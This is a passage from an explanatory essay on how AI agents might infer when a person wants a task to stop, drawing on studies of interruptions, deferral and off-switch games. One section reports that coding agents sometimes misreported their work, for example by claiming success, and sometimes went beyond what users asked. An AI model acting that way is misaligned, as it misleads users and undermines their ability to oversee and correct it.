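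The case for learning from interventions is strongest when people can't state their thresholds accurately. Laidlaw and Russell point out that people may find it hard to judge such questions in the abstract and may give biased answers. In Bugbee and Gonzalez's box experiment, people who had to state a threshold did worse than people who simply chose. A buyer, for example, may recognize a good quote without being able to say what makes it good.

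Even then, learning takes many similar searches under a stable threshold. A firm that buys a part once a year would wait nine years for its bracket, and prices would have changed by then. Such a firm is better off stating a rough number, because it will never have enough data to learn a precise one. A firm that runs hundreds of searches could state a number at the start and let the agent adjust it. It should set that number slightly low and review the results, because an agent that stops a little early and shows its work takes up less of the firm's time than one the firm has to stop.

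## What recorded interventions show about thresholds

The agent in the quote example can learn its firm's threshold from nine searches because its record includes the value of every quote and because every halt has the same cause. People's work with real agents produces far more data, but the data seldom have either feature.

### Why people interrupt a coding agent

The largest study of such data is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examines how people supervised the coding agent Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop.)

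Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Because Claude Code originally asked for approval by default, some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people changing a setting.

The reasons users interrupt an agent don't indicate that experienced users want it to stop sooner, although interruption rates alone might suggest this. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The table lists the common reasons, with an equivalent for each in the quote search.

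| Reason for interrupting | Share | Equivalent in the quote search | Evidence about the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing context or corrections | 32% | "Only ask suppliers that deliver within a week" | The firm wants the search to continue |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | The agent is stuck waiting for a reply, or has sent 30 queries | An upper bound only if the agent has searched too much |
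| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | "72 is good enough" | An upper bound |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% | The buyer phones the supplier to place the order | Possibly an upper bound |
| To change the requirements | 5% | The firm now needs a different part | None |

Only the third reason resembles a halt at a threshold, and it does so imperfectly, because a programmer who has had enough help may still have work to do but find it easier to finish without the agent.

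Clear halts are therefore rare. If they make up 7% of an experienced user's interruptions, they occur in about one turn in 160. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), so this user would need roughly 360 sessions to produce nine clear halts. Counting every "slow, hanging or excessive" interruption would reduce this to about 100 sessions, but many of those interruptions would have nothing to do with a threshold. The sessions would also cover many different tasks, which probably don't share one threshold.

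Half-finished code also has no obvious value, unlike a quote, so someone would have to score the work at each step before anyone could learn a threshold from coding sessions.

Uninterrupted turns are also weak evidence that the user wanted the agent to continue. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so most turns end before the user has had much time to object.

The study covers one company's models, and its data on interruptions come almost entirely from software work. Claude classified the reasons for the interruptions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying sessions to check its classifications.

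Anthropic's later report, from June 2026, examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, which include what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Users therefore seem to keep most of the control over the goal, although the 70% also includes choices such as which approach to take.

The same report shows that users don't always end a session because they are satisfied. Among sessions that ran into trouble, apparent novices abandoned 19% with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. An agent that treated every ending as a sign that the work was good enough would count these abandoned sessions as successes.

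According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier has reviewed actions by default in new sessions on most individual and team subscription plans since August 2026, so newer data contain fewer human decisions about individual actions. Users had been rejecting only 3% of requests to approve an action, but 39% of the plans Claude showed them. The low rate for actions may partly reflect approval fatigue, so decisions about Claude's plans may be a better guide to what people want.

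### Objections after the agent has stopped

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside Anthropic. It covers almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them from Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but sent a correction, a rejection or a failure report in 45.7%.

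Objections of this kind were about ten times as common as interruptions. They could help correct an agent that stops too early, as rejected results do in the quote search, but most objections to coding agents are about mistakes rather than how long the agent worked.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They found 16,118 episodes in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of these and misread the user's intent in 27%. Two other categories are closer to stopping. In 23% of episodes the agent misreported the state of its work, for example by claiming success, which can mean that it stopped too early. In 10% it went beyond what the user had asked for, which can mean that it continued for too long. (An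 episode could belong to more than one category.)

Two researchers who labelled the same 100 episodes agreed on the cause of the objection only 65% of the time. The model that labelled the full dataset matched their final answers 72% of the time. Anthropic's classification of reasons may be similarly uncertain.

Some objections never appear in the conversation. Baumann and colleagues compared what agents wrote with what developers kept, and found that developers discarded about 30% of the agents' code. An agent that learned only from the chat could mistake much of this silent rejection for approval.

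### Predicting when a person will step in

Other researchers have tried to predict interventions without asking what result the person was waiting for. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people each working through 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent, half of which the participants chose themselves. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, has 400 sessions. People stepped in to correct errors, add preferences they had left out (such as a brand of toothpaste), and deal with pages that the agent couldn't handle.

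Guo and colleagues grouped the participants by how often, how much and how late they intervened, and by whether they gave control back:

- Hands-off users rarely stepped in.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and took turns with the agent.
- Collaborative users made short, early corrections and then returned control.
- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and tended to keep control.

The researchers chose to use four groups rather than deriving that number from the data. But differences in style matter, because people with the same threshold can leave different records. Suppose two buyers both want the search to end at a saving of 80. One stops the agent promptly, while the other is hands-off and lets it run to its cap of ten queries, when the best saving averages 91. An agent that treated the second buyer's silence as a deliberate choice would set its threshold far too high.

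The researchers then trained models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the person would intervene. They report an improvement of 61.4–63.4%, measured in percentage points of accuracy. The table shows the underlying scores. The F1 score combines the share of predicted interventions that happened with the share of actual interventions that the model predicted, and a perfect score is 1.

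| Predictor | Steps predicted correctly | F1 score for interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts an intervention | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| Never predicts an intervention | 85.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training on CowCorpus | 68.1% | 0.286 |
| LLaVA 8B, before and after training | 18.3%, then 81.7% | 0, then 0.296 |
| Gemma 27B, before and after training | 23.9%, then 85.3% | 0.264, then 0.302 |

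The gain is large mainly because the two open models scored so low before training. After training, the better one was only as accurate as a rule that never predicts an intervention. Unlike that rule, it found some of the interventions, but its F1 score was only slightly higher than that of always predicting one. The test contained only about 37 interventions, so small differences between models mean little.

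These gains came from training on all the styles together, except hands-off, which had no interventions to predict. The researchers then trained LLaVA further on each of the other three styles separately. Each specialised version was generally the best at predicting when its own group would intervene. For the takeover group, however, the hands-on version did better, probably because takeover users had supplied only 11 interventions. Having so few examples makes stopping thresholds harder to learn, because a late takeover resembles a halt more than a quick correction does.

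Guo and colleagues also built an agent that asked for help only when their model predicted an intervention. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated the original agent. Only four of the sixteen had used both, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. Better-timed questions may well be useful, but an agent can time its questions well without knowing what result would satisfy the user.

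### What robot supervisors respond to

Korkmaz and Bıyık built a model of human interventions that accounts for the effort of stepping in. They tested it on ten people supervising a real robot arm that had to fit a block through a hole. The participants intervened roughly 30% to 40% of the time. The model's predictions of when they would intervene were better than those of a rule that always predicted no intervention and those of a neural network trained on earlier rounds.

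The effort term is the part of this model most like a threshold, because it determines how large an improvement must be before the person intervenes. Korkmaz and Bıyık set this term by hand rather than learning it from the interventions, using values from 3 to 150 partly because score scales differed across tasks. Their method learns how people want the robot to move, given an assumption about how readily they intervene.

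Their model also uses only the current situation, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people intervene when progress stalls, and built a model that takes past progress into account. It predicts that a person is likely to intervene when the robot's prospects have improved by less than a set amount over a set number of steps.

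This threshold was fitted to recorded interventions, but it applies to recent progress rather than to the result. The same setting was used for all eight participants and all three tasks. On data held back from the fitting, 17.5% of the predicted interventions were real, and the model predicted 60.6% of the real ones. Random guessing at the observed rate scored 8.4% on both measures. The model was still useful for simulations, where it ranked six robot-learning methods in the same order as real supervisors did.

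The supervisors' corrections were unreliable too. Judged by a separately trained reference model, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. About 30% of takeovers moved the robot further from its goal. People can be right that a robot is stuck and still choose a poor way to help it. Similarly, a halt shows that a firm wanted to end a search, but not that doing so was in its interest.

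A buyer who reacts to stalled progress could easily appear to have a threshold. Suppose a buyer halts after three queries in a row fail to beat the best quote, however good that quote is. Such runs become more common as the best quote improves, so this buyer halts at an average saving of about 85, close to the average of 90 for a buyer with a threshold of 80. But about 6% of the first buyer's halts come at savings below 60. Over nine searches, there is a 44% chance of at least one such misleading halt.

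An attentive buyer with a fixed threshold halts the search immediately after a new best quote, while a buyer who reacts to stalls halts it after a run of worse ones. The saving at each halt is not enough to tell these buyers apart, so an agent needs the whole sequence of quotes.

When a person intervenes also depends on what they can see. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) showed supervisors a forecast of where a simulated vehicle or robot was heading, so they could intervene before it made a mistake. If a buyer could see an agent's next ten planned queries, they might halt it at 70 because they objected to the plan, even if they wanted something better than 70.

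### How agents respond to a correction

People may also halt an agent because they doubt that it would respond well to a correction. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how well six models adapt to changed requests on 165 web tasks. A simulated user began with a request that was incomplete, incorrect or included unnecessary details. About 60% of the way through, the user added a requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a detail.

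When the user sent an update adding a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% when it never received the update. The weakest model, Mistral Large 3, completed less than a quarter with the update. Most successes came within about ten actions of the update. With the update, Opus generated 8% more text on average, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 generated 44% more. Most models generated the most extra text on tasks they failed both with and without the update.

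The comparison runs never received the new information, so the results don't show how many failures came from the interruption and how many from the difficulty of the task. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably adapt better. Still, a firm that expects a corrected agent to fail half the time might halt it at a saving of 70 and finish the search itself, when it would have let a more responsive agent continue.

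None of the simulated interruptions ended a task, so the experiment did not test whether an agent stops promptly when told to, or whether it hands over its best result so far.

### From predicting interventions to recovering thresholds

In these studies, models predicted with modest accuracy when people would step in, but none of the studies identified the result at which a person wanted a search to end. A model can learn that someone usually intervenes late without learning what result they were waiting for.

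*Morae* (2025) describes an agent that pauses to let blind and low-vision users make choices. For future work, the paper suggests scoring how much each step needs a pause and using a person's past interactions to learn how high the score must be before the agent pauses. This threshold would determine when to consult the user rather than when to stop.

Caplin and colleagues did estimate stopping thresholds from recorded choices among options of known value, but their students were searching for themselves.

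A similar experiment could test whether an agent can learn a supervisor's threshold. People would watch an agent look through options of known value, at a stated cost per look, and halt it when they wanted it to stop. The agent would sometimes have to continue past the likely threshold, and the software would have to record whether the person was watching. Each person would also do some searches alone, so the researchers could check whether the threshold inferred from that person's halts predicted where they stopped on their own.

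## Thresholds that depend on context the agent cannot see

Suppose delay costs the firm more on some days than on others. On calm days, each query in the quote search costs 0.5, so the firm's threshold is 90. On urgent days, when a production line is waiting for the part, a query costs 8 and the threshold is 60. The two kinds of day are equally common. The firm knows which kind of day it is, but the agent sees only the quotes.

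The agent's records might then include one search that the firm stopped at a saving of 65 and another that it let continue at 85. No single threshold fits both, so the agent can't narrow its estimate to one number as it can when the threshold is fixed.

### Context, noise and changed preferences

Hidden context here means facts that change the principal's threshold but that the agent does not observe. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term more broadly, for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data a model learns from, including random errors of judgment. A model that learns only from the feedback often can't distinguish such errors from real differences between cases, even though the two call for different responses.

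Suppose a query always costs 2, and the buyer who watches the searches stops them at 60 when nervous and at 90 when optimistic. The records would look just like those from urgent and calm days. But both thresholds net 75, while a constant threshold of 80 would net 80. An agent that asked about the buyer's mood and set its threshold to match would therefore lose the firm 5 per search compared with always using 80. If the days really do differ in urgency, the agent gains by asking.

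If the firm's preference changed in March and its threshold fell permanently from 90 to 60, the agent should discard its older records. Older records stay relevant when the threshold depends on whether the day is calm or urgent, because both kinds of day recur.

Some noise in a buyer's decisions shows up within a single search. A buyer who wavers from one quote to the next might continue when the best saving is 85, then stop after a quote of 30, although the best saving is still 85. A context that stays the same throughout the search would not cause this, but a buyer who reacts to stalled progress might do the same. Noise that lasts all day, such as a mood, would not show up this way.

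To distinguish those moods from context, the firm has to know how its decisions turned out. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proposes a suitable test, which groups cases that no available algorithm can tell apart and checks whether an expert's judgments track the outcomes within each group. The firm could take all searches with a best saving of 75 and compare the buyer's halts with the delay costs that later appeared in its accounts. If the buyer halted mostly on days when delay was expensive, the buyer knew something the agent did not.

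The test also gives a minimum value for the buyer's judgment. Within such a group, using it lowers the average squared error of predictions by at least

4 × (covariance of judgments and outcomes)²,

apart from a small approximation error. If the buyer is right about the kind of day 80% of the time, the covariance is 0.15. The error then falls from 0.25, which is the score for always predicting 50%, to 0.16.

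An expert doesn't have to be better than the algorithm overall to be useful. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that an expert can have information no algorithm could capture and still be much less accurate. In the chest X-ray task that Alur and colleagues studied, physicians did not beat the algorithms on average, but their judgment improved predictions for nearly 30% of patients.

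### Why more records do not help

Suppose the best saving is 75 and there is time for at most one more query. That query would raise the best saving by 25²/200 = 3.125 on average. Sending it gains the firm 2.625 on a calm day and loses it 4.875 on an urgent one. No rule can make the right choice on both days:

1. The agent's decision can depend only on what it has seen.
2. It has seen the same things on both days, so it sends the query with the same probability, *p*, on both.
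3. Compared with the right choice, it loses 2.625(1 − *p*) on a calm day and 4.875*p* on an urgent one.
4. No value of *p* makes both losses zero. The average loss is 1.3125 + 1.125*p*, so it is at least 1.3 per decision.

A longer record changes none of these steps. After a million searches, the agent could know that the threshold is 60 on half of all days and 90 on the others, but it would still give today a 50% chance of being urgent. The argument holds only if nothing the agent sees differs between the two kinds of day.

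*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) makes the same kind of argument about programs that learn by copying an expert. An unobserved confounder is a hidden factor that affects both the expert's action and its result. The program can't be sure of matching the expert if two possible worlds would produce the same observed data and no single policy would match the expert in both.

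In their example, a drone films drivers from above but can't see the tail light of the car in front, which the drivers respond to. In a simple version with two possible actions, the driver always chooses correctly and scores 1. From above, the choice looks like a coin toss wherever the cars are, so a program that copies this pattern perfectly scores 0.5. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the problem to a series of decisions, with a driver who hears car horns that the video data don't include.

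An agent that copied the firm in this way would aim for 60 or 90 at random. It would net 60.9 on average, compared with the firm's 75, because it would often aim for 90 on an urgent day.

Zhang and colleagues also prove exactly when a causal diagram guarantees that copying will work. The learner must observe enough to account for every link between the expert's action and the result, other than the action's own effect. If the tail light influenced the driver but not the result, a learner that copied the driver would do as well as the driver. The moody buyer is such a case, because an agent that chose 60 or 90 at random would net 75, as the buyer does. But the agent could do better by ignoring the buyer and stopping at 80.

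Asking people to compare options does not remove the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method of learning from comparisons, which developers use to train chatbots, ranks options by how often they win rather than by their average value, a rule voting theorists call a Borda count. Suppose 60% of days are calm, and someone who knows whether each day is calm compares thresholds of 60, 70 and 90. The threshold of 90 wins every comparison on calm days, so it ranks first overall. But it nets an average of only 60, compared with 71.3 for the threshold of 60 and 73.3 for the threshold of 70.

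Their remedy is to estimate a range of values for each option. A wide range is a sign that hidden context may matter, and on one set of chatbot ratings the method detected that some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An agent that found a wide range could use it as a cue to ask about the day, but could not work out the answer from the range alone.

### Three responses

If the agent can't tell what kind of day it is, it should use the average cost of a query, which is 4.25. This gives (100 − *r*)² = 850, so the best single threshold is about 70.8. The average payoff equals the threshold, as in every search of this kind.

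| Response | Payoff on calm days | Payoff on urgent days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent always stops at 70.8 | 83.7 | 58.0 | 70.8 |
| The agent asks which kind of day it is | 90.0 | 60.0 | 75.0, minus the cost of asking |
| The agent aims for 90 and the firm halts it at 60 on urgent days | 90.0 | 60.0 | 75.0, minus the cost of watching |
| The agent aims for 90 and nobody watches | 90.0 | 15.0 | 52.5 |

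A question before each task is therefore worth up to about 4.2. The agent can ask less often by waiting, because the answer matters only when its best saving is between 60 and 90. Below 60 it should continue on any day, and at 90 or above it should stop. The first saving of at least 60 is already 90 or more a quarter of the time, so the agent has to ask in only 75% of searches. Waiting to ask is better than never asking as long as each question costs less than about 5.5, but it only works if someone can answer quickly in the middle of a search.

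One answer can also cover several searches. If the firm sends out 20 searches on the same urgent day, the agent has to ask only once.

The third response avoids questions but depends on the firm watching the search. On an urgent day, the firm has to look at 1.9 new best quotes on average before one reaches 60, and on a calm day it doesn't need to look at any. If it reacts one query late, the average payoff falls to 73.3, which is still better than with a single threshold. The loss is larger if the firm isn't watching at all, because an agent that aims for 90 on an urgent day then spends 80 on queries. If the firm misses more than about 15% of urgent searches, the agent should aim for 70.8 instead of 90.

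### How well agents ask

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model agents. Its agent asks a question when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the burden on the user. Unlike an agent with a fixed confidence threshold, it asks more readily when the stakes are high.

An agent must also know which question to ask. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this with 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers and assigning nurses, in which an "operator" holds facts missing from the agent's records. To value each fact, a solver finds the plan with the smallest worst-case loss when the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. In the quote example, the single threshold with the smallest worst-case loss is 75, which loses 4.5 on either kind of day. Unlike the average loss of 4.2, this figure doesn't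 depend on how common urgent days are.

Many of the facts that affect the best plan have a "twin" that sounds equally important but doesn't affect it. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but only the first deadline changes the plan.

The four models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks when the models had to ask for the missing facts, and on 5% to 28% when they received every fact at the start. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins, so they were only slightly better than an agent that asks about everything equally. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked roughly 11 questions each on most of the larger tasks but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered there.

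The rules made asking harder than it often is in practice. The operator answered only questions about specific things, so "Are there any other constraints?" revealed nothing. If asked "Is there anything I should know about today?", a real buyer would probably mention the stopped production line.

But people don't always say why they object. When 19 people played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. In the quote example, a rejection without a reason is enough, because the firm would reject a saving of 72 only on a calm day. When there are many possible contexts, the agent learns from such a rejection that something is wrong, but not what to change.

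### Handing over the decision

An agent can also pass the whole decision to someone who knows the context. Learning to defer is the study of how a system can learn when to do this. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system to do two things: make predictions, and decide when to leave the prediction to an expert. If all mistakes are equally bad, the system should defer whenever

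chance that the expert is right ≥ chance that the system's best guess is right,

where both chances depend only on what the system can see.

At a best saving of 75, the agent has a 50% chance of being right about whether the firm wants to stop, and a buyer who knows the day is almost certain to be right. At 40 or 95, the agent is right without help. So it should defer to the buyer in the same cases where it should ask. To do this, the agent needs to know from past decisions that the buyer is better in these cases, but it doesn't need to know why.

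Mozannar and Sontag recommend training the system to predict and to decide which cases to hand to an expert at the same time, so that it concentrates on the cases it will keep. If it learns to predict first, it may waste its limited capacity on cases it will hand to the expert.

The expert's time also has a price. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states that consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) add the choice of what information to give the expert, and that information can have its own fee. For example, an agent might send the buyer only the best quote, or pay to have a supplier's references checked first.

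These methods need past cases in which someone later established the right answer. A firm rarely knows whether it stopped a search at the right point, because it never sees the quotes it did not request, but it may later learn what the delay cost.

### Who can decide alone

In these examples, the agent knows the quotes and the firm knows the day. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of divided knowledge in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their game, an AI can take an action at once, shut itself down, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch the AI off. In the original off-switch game of 2017, the human knows everything relevant, so the AI never loses by waiting. In the new version, each side may know something the other does not.

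One of their results is that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make the decision alone with no loss, even if neither side knows the full situation.

In their File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is of a legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code. The payoff from not running it is 0.

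| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. Running the code is worth an average of −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the human approves only on version 2.0. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code immediately and waits for approval only when the code is modern. The human still approves only on version 2.0. This adds the +3 payoff that the human would otherwise have refused, so the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Under the best policy, the AI therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational human half of the time.

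We might expect an AI to defer more to a better-informed human, but Garber and colleagues show that it may defer less. In another version of the game, there are three equally likely operating systems and two types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version number. Both types of code have a negative average payoff on version 1, so the AI should always wait and the human should approve only on version 2.0. This gives an average payoff of 1.

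Now suppose the human sees the full number. The only very bad outcome is running code B on version 1.0, which the human can prevent only by knowing that the code is B. If the AI runs code A immediately and waits only with code B, the human can infer from the wait that the code is B. The human then refuses on version 1.0 and approves on the other two. The average payoff rises to 4/3, although the AI loses 2 by running code A on version 1.1. If the AI always waited, the average would be only 7/6.

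The AI defers less here because waiting also sends the human a message, and the human's extra knowledge makes a different message more useful. Garber and colleagues find similar cases where the human draws no conclusions from being asked, so the effect does not depend entirely on messages.

Their results assume that both sides want the same outcome, whereas the agents in economists' models of delegation are biased. They also assume that the human is rational, both sides know the structure of the game, they play only once, and asking does not lower the payoff. The policy is optimal only for the stated payoffs, so a principal who also values control for its own sake may want the AI to wait more often.

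If either a firm or its agent can tell the other everything it knows, the other can decide alone when to stop. The firm can tell the agent that today is urgent and let the agent decide, or the agent can report every new best quote and let the firm decide. Both arrangements net 75 before the cost of communication, but the first requires only one word from the firm.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking. It builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an AI chooses between acting and asking at each step of a longer task. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot discovers that a shelf is about to collapse, but its operator thinks the chance of danger is only 30%. Lifting the load is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so the operator expects a gain of 49 and would approve the lift.

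If the operator treats the robot's question as routine, asking reduces the payoff by 100 and changes nothing, so the robot lifts the load and the stack falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, the operator stops it. The robot can't be sure the operator minds this danger, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that they do exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. An agent's questions would be less useful as warnings if it asked about everything.

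### When a proxy restores learning

The limit on learning holds only partly if the agent sees a proxy, meaning a fact that varies with the context, such as the word "urgent" in the firm's request. The table shows what the agent could achieve with proxies of different accuracy.

| Accuracy of the proxy | Threshold when it indicates a calm day | Threshold when it indicates an urgent day | Average payoff | Most that a question is still worth |
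|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 70.8 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 4.2 |
| 80% | 80.0 | 63.9 | 72.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 84.2 | 61.9 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 86.8 | 60.9 | 73.9 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 90.0 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

A proxy that is right 80% of the time recovers only about a quarter of the loss, so asking a quick question is still worthwhile. The agent also has to learn what the proxy means from past searches in which the firm's reactions showed what kind of day it was. The proxy becomes useless if staff start marking every request as urgent.

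History can also be a proxy. If a stopped production line usually takes several days to repair, a halt at 65 yesterday means today is probably urgent.

In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) use history in two ways. Their example is a program that learns to price airline tickets from past prices. The airline's experts know about seasons and events that are missing from the data. The recorded prices also depend on fluctuating operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set their margins.

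Recent history gives clues about the season, but it also reflects the same cost fluctuations as the current price, so a program that copied prices would learn the fluctuations too. Shao and colleagues assume that each fluctuation adds to the price and is unrelated to fluctuations more than a set number of steps earlier. Older history then helps predict the current situation but is unrelated to the current fluctuation, which makes it what economists call an instrument. Among cases with the same older history, the fluctuations average out to zero, so the program can recover the experts' intended prices on average.

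Without such assumptions, recovering the experts' policy is generally impossible. Even with them, the program learns only what the experts would do on average given the history, so it can still be wrong about a season that has left no trace in that history. The longer the fluctuations last, the less useful the older history becomes. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) extends the approach to hidden factors that influence any number of actions in a row.

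### When feedback within the task restores learning

An agent may also discover the context as it works. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole game. The expert knows which lever is correct, but the learner sees only a "right" or "wrong" signal after each pull, and the signal is sometimes false. As long as the signal carries some information, a learner that interprets it properly eventually plays as well as the expert.

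A learner that only copies recorded games can fail badly because it treats its own past actions as if the expert had chosen them. In one setting, it chose its first lever at random and was still pulling it after 2,000 turns, so it was right in only a fifth of games. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 95% of the time, and the signal is false 40% of the time. Each pull then multiplies the learner's odds that this lever is correct, compared with any other, by 0.95/0.0125 = 76, while a "wrong" signal divides those odds by only 1.5.

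An agent trained on the firm's past searches could make the same mistake. The firm continues past a saving of 70 only on calm days. If the agent happens to continue past 70 on an urgent day, it may treat its own decision as evidence that the day is calm and hold out for 90. The agent's decision is not evidence about the day, although the firm's silence is if the firm is watching.

The remedy is to train the learner on the results of its own actions, either with an expert who can say what to do next or by letting it practise in the task. Swamy and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to run at a speed only the expert knew. When the robots were given a record of their last few steps, those trained only to copy the expert did worse, but those trained with the expert's corrections did not decline as sharply. The proofs assume that the learner's observations eventually reveal the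 context and that it can recover from early mistakes. They also cover average performance over a long task, so they provide little assurance about a search that ends after three queries.

If the agent in the quote search sees the cost of each query as soon as it sends it, the agent learns from the first query what kind of day it is. It would send that query on any day, so it reaches the full 75 without asking anyone. A bill that arrives a month later is too late for today's search, but the firm can learn from it which past searches were urgent, and the agent can use those records to check how reliable a proxy is.
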